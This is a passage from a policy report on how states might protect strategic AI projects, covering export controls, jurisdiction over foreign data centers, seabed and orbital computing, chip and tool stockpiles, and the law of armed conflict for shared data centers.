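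The same rule requires licenses for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. Qualifying American companies can equip data centers in those countries without a license if the exporter reports the shipments.

Losing access to rented chips could slow Chinese developers that depend on them. Sabotage might delay them too, but the United States can try to slow them through licensing, without damaging anything. It can't take back models that Chinese companies have already trained, and enforcement will depend on data center operators finding out who their customers really are.

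Russia is also under an American arms embargo, so the rule could apply to Russian companies that rent GPUs in Central Asia, at least where the data centers use advanced American chips and the amount of computing counts as significant.

### Who can give orders at a foreign site

Several governments can claim authority over the same data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main legal grounds for such claims. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

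Suppose a Chinese lab rents Nvidia chips from an American cloud company in Singapore. The governments involved would have different powers:

| Government | Basis for its claim | What it could order | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, as host | Territory | Inspections, disclosure of data, seizure of equipment, a power cut | Encryption, if the keys are elsewhere |
| United States, as the operator's home | Nationality | Disclosure of data and customer records; an end to the lab's access | Conflict with Singaporean law |
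| United States, as the source of the chips | Export controls | A license for supplying or using the chips | Weak enforcement abroad; substitutes from other countries |
| China, as the lab's home | Nationality | Disclosure of the lab's data and weights; changes to its work | The lab's lack of control over the building and chips |

A legal claim doesn't guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues write that the outcome depends on each government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and international agreements. The host has a practical advantage because its police can enter the building. Even a friendly host may use its powers. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It suspended the order in November.

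American jurisdiction reaches a long way. Richardson and colleagues examined 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total investment value, and 56% of the value of those with reported AI uses. An earlier estimate put 54% of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. If investment is a fair guide to capacity, the share within reach of American jurisdiction is

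0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

or about 76%. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the foreign investment. If American companies have the same share of that part as of the rest, the figure rises to about 88%. On the other hand, China discloses little about its data centers, which would make both figures too high.

The data end in late 2024, so they miss the campus in Abu Dhabi, whose $30 billion first phase equals about a twelfth of all the investment in the dataset. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The UAE has authority over the site, while the United States has authority over the operators and the supply of chips. The United States could probably make the site useless to the UAE by ordering the operators to leave and stopping the supply of parts, and the UAE could make it useless to the operators by cutting the power.

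Some host countries offer to give up part of their authority over foreign data. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that protects the servers much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials can't enter the premises without Estonia's consent. Kazakhstan plans to host foreign governments' data in its "Data Center Valley" and promises them full legal sovereignty over it, according to Forbes Kazakhstan's *В «Долине ЦОДов» планируют размещать данные иностранных государств* (2026). Such a promise helps protect against searches and court orders, but it doesn't stop a third country from attacking, and the host could break it in a crisis.

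### Does a host's consent deter a strike?

A host's consent makes it lawful for the project to be there but gives the project little legal protection from attack. A rival that bombs the site is using force on the host's territory, whether or not the host approved of the project. Consent can also count against the host, because the attacker may treat the host as a participant. If the host did not know what the project was for, the rival could ask it to shut the project down. A host that knowingly agreed is more likely to refuse, and the rival must then choose between pressuring the host, sabotaging the site and bombing it.

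The law of neutrality does not clearly settle what a neutral host must do in wartime. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbids warring states to set up radio stations on neutral soil to communicate with their forces. But it does not require a neutral state to stop them from using its own or privately owned telegraph and telephone lines. A commercial data center that serves foreign customers looks more like the telephone lines, while one that a foreign military built for its own use looks more like the radio station.

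The decision to strike probably depends more on who would retaliate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival values stopping a project at 100, a strike would work 80% of the time, and the rival would lose 1,000 from full retaliation. Before counting retaliation, the strike is worth 80 on average, so the rival is deterred if it thinks the chance of full retaliation is above 8%. That chance might be 30% if the site is in a nuclear power's own territory, 15% in a treaty ally, and 5% in a country that nobody has promised to defend. Moving the project from home to that last country would remove the deterrent.

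Moving AI projects abroad has a serious drawback for the United States and China. Each can threaten nuclear retaliation for a major attack on its homeland, but the threat is less believable when the target is a company's building in another country. Moving makes more sense for a country such as Ukraine or Estonia, which has no nuclear weapons and can find a host with stronger protection than its own.

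Recent conflicts suggest that some host countries are much better protected from attack than others. From 2022 to 2025, most Western weapons for Ukraine passed through Poland, a NATO member. Russia bombed the weapons after they reached Ukraine but did not openly attack the Polish airport and railways that carried them. Poland blamed Russian intelligence for arson and for an explosion on a railway line in November 2025, so Poland's alliance may have pushed Russia toward covert attacks. In September 2025, Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Qatar, although Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East and had let Hamas keep an office there with American encouragement. Israel's prime minister later apologized to Qatar, which suggests that the attack had diplomatic consequences for Israel, but the prospect of those consequences had not prevented it.

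American troops in the UAE did not prevent Iran's attacks and were part of the reason for them. An AI developer that wants an ally's protection therefore has to consider whether the ally's forces will deter attacks on the area or attract them.

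## Computing at sea and in orbit

A project can also try to escape attack by moving its computers underwater, onto ships or trucks, or into orbit. Everything engineers had built there by late 2026 was tiny compared with a frontier training site, and most of the builders wanted cheaper cooling or power rather than protection. The table compares each type with New Carlisle, the largest AI site, whose computing hardware draws about 1,037 megawatts.

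| Type | Example | Power | Number needed to match New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed site | Lingang, near Shanghai | 2.3 MW in the first phase; 24 MW planned | 43 complete sites |
| Barge | Stockton, California | About 7 MW | About 150 |
| Ship | Japanese conversion, planned for 2027 | 20 to 73 MW | 14 to 52 |
| Road container | Commercial models | About 1 MW | About 1,000 |
| Satellite | SpaceX's AI1, not yet launched | 0.12 MW | About 8,600 |

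### Capsules on the seabed

Seawater is a free and steady coolant. MERICS's *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers* reports that a site off Hainan, in southern China, is 40 to 60% more power efficient than ordinary data centers. Wang and Chen's *Data hubs advance digital economy* (2025) reports that the site's developer plans to install 100 capsules there in three phases. The developer finished the first phase in November 2023 and opened an AI computing center in February 2025.

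The Lingang site draws its power from an offshore wind farm. *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 2.3-megawatt first phase with one capsule, two power cables and a control center on shore. A later Tom's Hardware article, *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center has entered full operation*, describes a 24-megawatt facility with 2,000 servers. It is unclear whether all 24 megawatts are running.

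Microsoft earlier tried running servers underwater off Scotland. Clubic's *Data center sous-marin* (2026) reports that the company gave up the idea even though these servers failed only an eighth as often as servers on land. When something breaks, a crew has to raise the capsule to repair it.

The seabed offers limited protection. The Lingang capsules are 10 kilometers offshore and only 10 meters down, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Underwater data center linked to offshore wind farm off Shanghai coast*. That much water stops aerial drones and fragments, but it transmits shock very well. By the standard formula for TNT, a 50-kilogram charge exploding 10 meters away produces a peak pressure of about 17 megapascals in water, compared with about 0.1 megapascals in air, although the pulse in water is much shorter. Divers, torpedoes or underwater drones could deliver such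 a charge.

An attacker could also cut the capsules' cables instead of attacking the capsules themselves. In December 2024, a tanker's dragging anchor apparently broke Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, and repairs took about six months. The Lingang site's location is also public, since the local government's website places it between two phases of the wind farm.

### Ships, barges and trucks

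In 2021, the company Nautilus opened a data center on a barge at Stockton with about 7 megawatts of servers. In 2025, the shipping line Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and the power company Kinetics announced plans to convert a cargo ship into a data center of 20 to 73 megawatts. Both designs keep the vessel at a berth, where it is about as easy to hit as a building on the quay.

A data center on the open sea would have to generate its own electricity. The largest container ships have engines of about 80 megawatts, so it would take at least 13 of them to match New Carlisle, each burning more than 300 tonnes of fuel a day. The ships would have to exchange updates by satellite, which is practical only with low-communication training. A missile flying to preset coordinates can't hit a moving ship, but radar satellites can find large ships, and Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with cheap sea drones.

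Trucks are much easier to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers and related targets without one confirmed kill of a launcher. But a launcher needs very little power. A 1-megawatt container can hold seven of Nvidia's GB300 racks, with about 500 chips in total, enough to run perhaps two or three copies of a frontier model. If it runs on diesel, it burns about 6,000 liters a day. One tanker truck could supply five containers for a day, so a thousand containers would need 200 tanker loads every day, and that traffic would be hard to hide.

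A state that lost its data centers could therefore keep running a trained model from a few trucks, but could not train the next one that way.

### Who is building in orbit

On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorized SpaceX to launch Starmind, a constellation of up to a million data center satellites. The satellites would be 70 to 75 meters long and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to Szondy (2026), *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

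The first satellite model, AI1, will supply its computers with 120 kilowatts continuously and 150 at peak, according to TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026). That is roughly what a single GB300 rack draws. A gigawatt would take about 8,300 satellites, and the full million would provide 120 gigawatts.

The license requires one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would have to launch almost 700 satellites a day for two years to meet the last one. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business and others thought the project could take centuries. SpaceX sought permission for 42,000 of its Starlink communications satellites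 and has slightly more than 11,000 in orbit. Given that record, a million by 2040 looks very unlikely, but 8,300 looks achievable if the new satellites work and are not too heavy, since the company has already launched more than that.

SpaceX told investors that launches could begin in 2028, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has guessed at the third quarter of 2027. But the company's own filing warned that orbital AI computing relies on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable (The Washington Times, 2026).

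The hardware already in orbit is experimental:

- **Google** launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its AI chips on October 1, 2026, as part of Project Suncatcher. It plans to launch two more in 2027, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*. Inquisitr reports that Blue Origin is to carry out the project's first dedicated heavy-lift launch in 2029.
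- **Starcloud**, a startup backed by Nvidia, reportedly trained an AI model on one Nvidia chip in orbit in December 2025.
- **China** launched 12 satellites in May 2025 for its Three-Body Computing Constellation, which is to have more than 2,000.

Each satellite in the Chinese plan is to perform a little over 700 trillion operations a second. If the figures count the same kind of operation, two thousand satellites would together match about 700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, which is far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

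### The cooling limit

There is no air or water in orbit to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator that emits from both sides gives off

*q* = 2εσ*T*⁴

watts per square meter, where *T* is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε is its emissivity, a measure of how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. At 300 K, about 27°C, with an emissivity of 0.9,

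*q* = 2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 830 W/m²

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 830 W/m² ≈ 1.2 million m², or 1.2 square kilometers

The radiator also absorbs heat. At an altitude of 550 kilometers, a panel turned edge-on to both Earth and the Sun still absorbs about 110 watts per square meter of Earth's infrared radiation, which raises the required area to 1.4 square kilometers. If the Sun shone fully on one side and the surface absorbed a fifth of the light, the required area would be about 2.2 square kilometers. A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because its output rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 330 K (57°C), the original 1.2 square kilometers shrinks to 0.83.

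Spread over 8,300 satellites, 1.2 square kilometers comes to about 145 square meters each, a little more than half a tennis court. Cooling is therefore a problem of weight and engineering rather than an absolute barrier. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) reports that Google reached a similar conclusion that year, finding that physics does not rule out computing in orbit but that heat, links to the ground and reliability still need work. Maxwell reports that the chips on Google's first satellite can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to cool down.

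### Launch mass and cost

NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), an assessment from the University of Virginia, puts the cost of 1 gigawatt of data center capacity in orbit at $135.6 billion over five years, compared with $16.6 billion on the ground. Neither figure includes the chips. The estimate comes from a model by Andrew McCalip, which assumes a launch price of $1,600 per kilogram and 37 watts of power per kilogram of satellite. At that ratio, 1 gigawatt requires about 27,000 tonnes of satellites.

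The model actually launches more than that. NSDPI reports that the total would fall to $58.9 billion if launches cost $1 per kilogram, which implies a mass of

($135.6 billion − $58.9 billion) ÷ $1,599 per kg ≈ 48,000 tonnes

Most of the extra mass comes from the model's assumption that the satellites are in sunlight only 60% of the time. NSDPI itself describes orbits with almost constant sunlight, which SpaceX and Google intend to use. In such an orbit the cost would probably be $80 to 90 billion, still about five times the cost on the ground. SpaceX's Starship rocket, which is still in development, is meant to carry roughly 100 tonnes, so it would take 270 to 480 launches.

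Costs could fall much further. In one NSDPI scenario, computing in orbit becomes slightly cheaper than on the ground, at $15.4 billion. This requires launches at $30 per kilogram, satellites that produce 100 watts per kilogram at less than half the present hardware cost, and far fewer chip failures. NSDPI calls that launch price ambitious even for 2040. A government that wanted protection might pay extra, but for the same money it could build several spare gigawatts on land.

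### Links, radiation and repair

NSDPI predicts that training will be among the first uses of orbital data centers because it can tolerate slow links to the ground, but Google's results suggest that inference will be easier. Google's chips survived a radiation dose equal to about five years in orbit. However, Maxwell reports roughly one error per million operations in ordinary inference, where an operation is presumably a whole answer rather than a single calculation. An occasional wrong answer may be acceptable, but an undetected error in training can spread to every chip. If each chip made one undetected error a year, a training run on 100,000 chips would have about 270 a day.

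Conventional training also needs very fast links between satellites. A laser signal weakens with distance, so the satellites would have to fly in formation, perhaps only hundreds of meters apart. In a bench test, one pair of Google's transceivers sent 800 gigabits per second each way, according to Particle's *Google Unveils Project Suncatcher to Build Solar-Powered AI Data Centers in Orbit*. The finished links would need tens of terabits per second. Google's longer-term designs have groups of more than 80 satellites. If each satellite had AI1's 120 kilowatts, a group of 80 would have 9.6 megawatts, less than a hundredth of New Carlisle's power. Low-communication training might let many such groups work together.

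Nobody can go up to replace a broken chip, so operators will mostly replace whole satellites. If each satellite lasts five years, a gigawatt constellation needs about 1,700 new ones every year.

### Attacking an orbital data center

Satellites are easy to find because their orbits are predictable and both radars and amateur astronomers track them. The FCC has also drawn up rules that would require operators to share tracking data. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects that enemies would try to jam, hack, dazzle or disable orbital data centers, as they would other satellites. China, Russia, India and the United States have all destroyed their own satellites with missiles.

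A single giant satellite would be an obvious target. NSDPI argues that a constellation is much safer, because the surviving satellites could carry on after any single strike. The cost and number of interceptors needed support this for missile attacks. On NSDPI's cost assumptions, a 120-kilowatt satellite would cost about $8 million to build and launch, before chips. An American SM-3 interceptor, the type that destroyed a failing satellite in 2008, costs more than $10 million. Destroying a tenth of a one-gigawatt constellation would take over 800 interceptors, probably more than any state has.

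The satellites still share a good deal, and an attacker could aim at that instead:

- **Software.** In July 2025, a software failure took Starlink's whole network down for about two and a half hours. Malware might do the same for longer.
- **Ground equipment.** Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network without touching the satellite. A constellation with many ground stations could lose several, and a training run might continue with none, but users would be cut off if enough of them failed.
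- **Launch sites.** SpaceX uses only a few. If an attacker kept them closed, a constellation of five-year satellites would lose about a fifth of its capacity each year.
- **The space environment.** In 1962, an American nuclear test 400 kilometers up created a belt of radiation that damaged about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. A nuclear explosion is the nearest thing to a single strike on a whole constellation. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

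Satellites that train models would also be more exposed than satellites that only run finished ones. A formation a few hundred meters across is a compact target, and debris from one broken satellite could hit its neighbors.

Debris would also harm bystanders. China's 2007 anti-satellite test, at about 860 kilometers, left more than 3,000 trackable fragments, many of which are still in orbit. A Russian test in 2021, at about 480 kilometers, produced more than 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. Most debris at 480 kilometers falls within a few years, but at 1,000 kilometers, the top of Starmind's range, it can stay up for centuries. The Lowy Institute notes that weather forecasting, navigation and disaster response could suffer in countries that had no part in the conflict.

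The debris from destroying an orbital data center could discourage an attack, since China and the United States both rely heavily on satellites in low orbit. A state with few satellites would have less reason to hold back. A major space power would be more likely to choose jamming or hacking, which leave no debris but still risk escalation. The Lowy Institute warns that the victim might see an attack on an orbital data center as the start of a wider campaign against its satellites.

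## Stockpiling chips and chipmaking equipment

An AI project needs chips wherever it runs them, and very few companies can make the best ones, so a rival can hold a project back without attacking its data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware "for months or years". The obvious defense is to buy chips and chipmaking equipment before the supply is cut off. China has done this on a large scale since 2022, mainly because of American export controls, and its purchases are the best evidence of how much a stockpile can help.

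### A handful of suppliers

AI accelerators, chips that train and run models, combine one or more silicon dies that do the calculations with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply the dies with data. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced dies, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the HBM. HBM now accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

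Chipmakers in turn depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. According to *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML also ships 90% of immersion machines, an older type that shines deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. The Netherlands has kept extreme ultraviolet machines from China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers use immersion machines instead, exposing the most critical layers two to four times, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

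China can cut off supplies too. According to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from there. In 2025 China stopped sending rare earths and magnets to the United States. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume chip sales to China to restart the shipments.

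### What keeps in storage

| Item | How long it keeps | What reduces its value sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Many years, if dry | Newer chips do more work per watt |
| HBM | Many years, if dry | New accelerators use newer types of memory |
| Dies | Many years, in dry nitrogen | Each die fits only one chip design |
| Lithography and etching tools | Decades, with regular service | Wear, and a lack of parts or software |
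| Spare parts | Years for metal and optics, less for seals | A switch to a different tool |
| Photoresist | Often under a year, refrigerated | Heat and contamination |

Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a lithography machine exposes. Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the kind that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). China could therefore run short of usable photoresist within about a year of a full cutoff, even if it had hundreds of working machines.

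### What China bought ahead of the controls

The most detailed figures come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Ascend is Huawei's line of AI accelerators.

| Item | Amount | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 accelerators | $4.6 billion | Late January to early April 2025 | Nvidia's accounts |
| HBM | 13 million stacks | Mostly by the end of 2024 | Patel and colleagues |
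| Dies that TSMC made for Huawei | More than 2.9 million | Up to late 2024 | Patel and colleagues |
| Immersion lithography machines | About 90, for $5–7 billion | 2024 | Fedasiuk and Torres |
| Chipmaking tools for Huawei alone | $7.3 billion | 2024 | Patel and colleagues |

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia had another $2.5 billion worth of H20s ready to sell that quarter when the United States began requiring an export license.

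Huawei's 910C accelerator contains two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the stockpiled dies were enough for about 1.45 million accelerators and the stockpiled memory for about 1.6 million. Huawei obtained the dies in violation of export controls, whereas Samsung could legally sell HBM to China until the last day of 2024. TrendForce, citing the think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei judged its HBM stock sufficient for a year's production.

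Many of the lithography machines described as stockpiled by China are already in use. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports a total of 343 immersion machines, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometer chips, a generation that TSMC first mass-produced in 2018. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough machines for three years of expansion, according to a Financial Times report cited in 自由時報's *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026). The industry association SEMI put China's 2024 spending on all types of chipmaking equipment at about $49.6 billion, over 40% of the world total.

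### Chinese output in late 2026

China can now print far more dies than it can supply with memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year. If each wafer gives 20 good dies, about a quarter of those printed, the 1.6 million dies Huawei wanted for 2026 would take 80,000 wafers, or 15% of that capacity. Fedasiuk and Torres also think China's machines can almost certainly print that many.

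The forecasts for memory were much lower. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Huawei would have to get the rest of the memory from its stockpile or from abroad.

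The shortage persisted in the autumn. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50% within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and that its rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. The shortage may soon ease if the maker is a Chinese factory, but it may get worse if Huawei is using up old stock.

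### How fast a stockpile loses value

Chips in storage barely deteriorate, but the amount of computing that a leading model requires keeps growing. If the largest training runs grow by a factor *g* each year, chips that match the largest run today cover

1 / *gᵗ*

of the largest run after *t* years. With fourfold growth, they cover a sixteenth of it after two years. Epoch AI has put the growth at about fivefold a year, which leaves a twenty-fifth. The record for computing capacity at one site has grown more slowly, doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate the chips would still cover about an eleventh.

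A bigger stockpile helps less than its size suggests. With fivefold growth, a project that buys ten times as many chips as today's largest run needs can keep up for

ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years

or 17 months. Buying a hundred times as many extends this only to 34 months.

The same arithmetic applies to China's hoard of memory. Suppose that Huawei had turned all of it into 1.6 million 910Cs, and that one developer used every one of them for a 100-day run. Each chip can perform about 780 trillion operations a second, and a large run might achieve 35% of that:

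1.6 × 10⁶ × 7.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations

The largest run in the world in December 2026 probably takes about 5 × 10²⁷, if growth since 2025 has stayed fivefold a year. The entire hoard would cover about three quarters of that run. Two years later, at the same growth rate, it would cover only 3% of the largest run. In reality, many companies share these chips and use many of them for inference.

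This decay matters less to a state that only wants to keep using a model it already has. Unless some break, chips that run 10,000 copies of a model today will still run 10,000 copies of it in two years. Better algorithms also let old chips train better models, though rivals with newer chips benefit from the same algorithms.

### Tools need parts and service

A stockpiled chip provides a fixed amount of computing, but a lithography machine can help make new chips for decades. Each machine China bought in 2024 can in theory expose 2.4 million wafer layers a year.

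Even so, steady production doesn't keep pace with exponential growth in the largest run. A state that starts with enough chips for the largest run, and makes the same number each year, has three times as many after two years. If the largest run has grown 25-fold by then, the state can cover 12% of it, compared with 4% if it had made no more chips.

The machines also need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML's own staff often carry out in China. Some of the parts are American, including light sources from Cymer in California. If ASML left and a tenth of the working machines failed every six months, about two thirds would still be running after two years and about a third after five. Engineers could keep more running by stripping broken machines for parts, although the machines might lose accuracy before they failed.

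Chinese factories are preparing for a loss of service on their ASML machines. They maintain and upgrade them with reverse-engineered components and parts from unofficial dealers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Stockpiled parts can be more useful when a Chinese tool closely copies a foreign one. An industry source in SemiWiki's *China’s hoard of chip-making tools* said the Chinese version of an American etching machine was so exact that the same spare parts fitted both.

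Chinese chip factories already use many domestic tools outside lithography. About 35% of their installed equipment is Chinese, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). Chinese companies have 10.2% of the world market for etching and cleaning tools but only 0.2% of the market for lithography, according to *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

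That may change slowly. A Shanghai company began mass-producing immersion machines in 2026 and aimed to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. The two years' output would be little more than a quarter of what China bought from ASML in 2024, and some critical parts still come from Japan.

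### Outlasting sanctions or replacing losses

Finished chips lose value in storage, so a buyer stockpiling against sanctions does better to use them immediately. Only components that can't yet be assembled, such as dies waiting for memory, need to be stored. A large domestic supply of chips has become more valuable to Chinese developers since November 2026, when the United States restricted their access to advanced chips in foreign data centers.

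A reserve of chips must be stored away from the data center to survive an attack on it. Matching the power draw of the hardware at New Carlisle, the largest AI site, would take about 7,300 Nvidia GB300 racks, which would cover some 5,000 square meters, less than a soccer field. At roughly $4 million a rack, they would cost $29 billion, and after a year in storage they might provide only a fifth of the computing power used in the largest training run. The owner would also need spare transformers and cooling equipment, or a second site with power ready.

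Most projects would do better to install the extra chips at a second site and use them. The chips would earn money in peacetime, and a strike on the first site would leave them intact. Storing them in a warehouse is better mainly if the owner lacks electricity for a second site or wants to keep the reserve secret.

Sanctions and attacks can also coincide. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Yandex, for example, could not easily have replaced the American-designed chips in its supercomputers. China would be better off because it makes chips itself. But if an attack destroyed 500,000 of its accelerators, replacing them would take 20 months at 300,000 a year, the upper end of what Patel and colleagues thought domestic memory would allow in 2026.

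Stockpiled lithography machines are of little help soon after an attack because a wafer usually spends three months or more in the factory before it yields finished chips. The factory is also a large, fixed site that depends on steady power and very clean air, so an attacker who can reach data centers can probably shut it down too.

### Does hoarding look like preparation for war?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state reveals its intentions when it protects its AI projects. The same could be true of stockpiles, which also weaken a rival's threats. Western analysts already disagree about whether China is stockpiling oil and grain to prepare for a war over Taiwan.

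Purchases of chips and tools are harder to interpret, because a company that expects sanctions or a shortage would buy the same things. Purchases by state-owned companies look more suspicious. The share of foreign toolmakers' sales that went to Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled from 2022 to 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Yet the American reports on this buying describe it mostly as a way around export controls. A large reserve of unused working accelerators would be more alarming, since it makes little commercial sense. Rivals might discover such a reserve through chip sales records, which can also help them find hidden projects.

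### Do export controls cause hoarding?

The timing of China's purchases strongly suggests that the controls increased them. The United States announced its restrictions on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Between those dates, Samsung sent China about 7 million stacks, more than half of the 13 million that China acquired in all. The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies had been stockpiling HBM since early that year because they expected controls. CXMT bought years' worth of chipmaking tools because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which hadn't happened by September 2025.

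Gaps between allies' rules give buyers more time to stockpile. Fedasiuk and Torres count two years between the American controls of 2022 and the Dutch measures of September 2024, which closed much of the gap. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, could create another delay. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* reports that the bill would ban sales and servicing of immersion machines for five Chinese companies, but would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. At the 2024 rate, Chinese companies could buy about 37 more machines in that time.

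Hoarding has only partly offset the controls. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of 300,000. The entire memory hoard was enough for 1.6 million, or less than four months of production at the higher rate. The controls may do the United States more harm in the long run if they help China replace foreign suppliers. Hale's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (2026) describes a report that concludes they already have. China's share of ASML's sales fell from over a third in 2024 to about 16% in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Tighter rules, earlier stockpiling and ASML's growing sales elsewhere could all have contributed.

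A government can give buyers less time to stockpile by enforcing new export rules immediately. In October 2023 the United States told Nvidia that restrictions due to start in November applied at once. Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered $4 billion of Nvidia's chips for delivery in 2024.

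## Placing strategic AI work among civilian services

Bunkers, spare sites and stockpiles help a project survive an attack or recover from it. A state could also try to deter an attack through commingling, which means running strategic AI work in facilities that also serve civilians. If a missile that stops a military AI training run also cuts off hospital records, card payments and phone networks, the attacker may break the law of armed conflict, lose support abroad and invite retaliation.

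Placing strategic AI work among civilian services protects it only if civilians depend on the same building. A frontier training run fills whole halls with closely linked chips, so a large training site may have few civilian users. Inference is easier to combine with civilian services, because the same chips can process a hospital's query and then an army's. Mixed sites already exist. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that two of the Yandex data centers Ukraine struck handled both everyday cloud services and AI.

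### Sharing for convenience and sharing as a shield

Armed forces share data centers with civilians mostly because commercial clouds offer more than they could build themselves. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues that only commercial providers can currently manage computing on the scale modern militaries need. Israel gives much the same reason for using commercial providers, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March 2026 strikes.

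A state is deliberately shielding military AI work if it houses that work with civilian services because it expects the presence of civilians to deter an attack. From outside, this may look the same as ordinary sharing. Better evidence of intent would be that the state turned down a suitable separate site, or moved hospital records into a building after the military project had started there. There is no well-documented case of a state deliberately shielding an AI project in this way.

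A commercial cloud provider can also stop serving a project it hosts. In 2025 Microsoft cut off cloud services to an Israeli military intelligence unit that had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

### When a shared data center becomes a target

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but customary law binds them to similar rules on targeting. The rules apply only in armed conflict, but bombing another state usually starts one, so they would cover even the first missile strike on an AI project. The UN Charter separately governs whether the attacker may use force at all.

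An attacker has to answer four questions:

1. Does the site make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use?
2. Would destroying or disabling it bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time?
3. Could another weapon, target or method reduce the harm to civilians without giving up that advantage?
4. Would the civilian harm that remains be excessive compared with the advantage?

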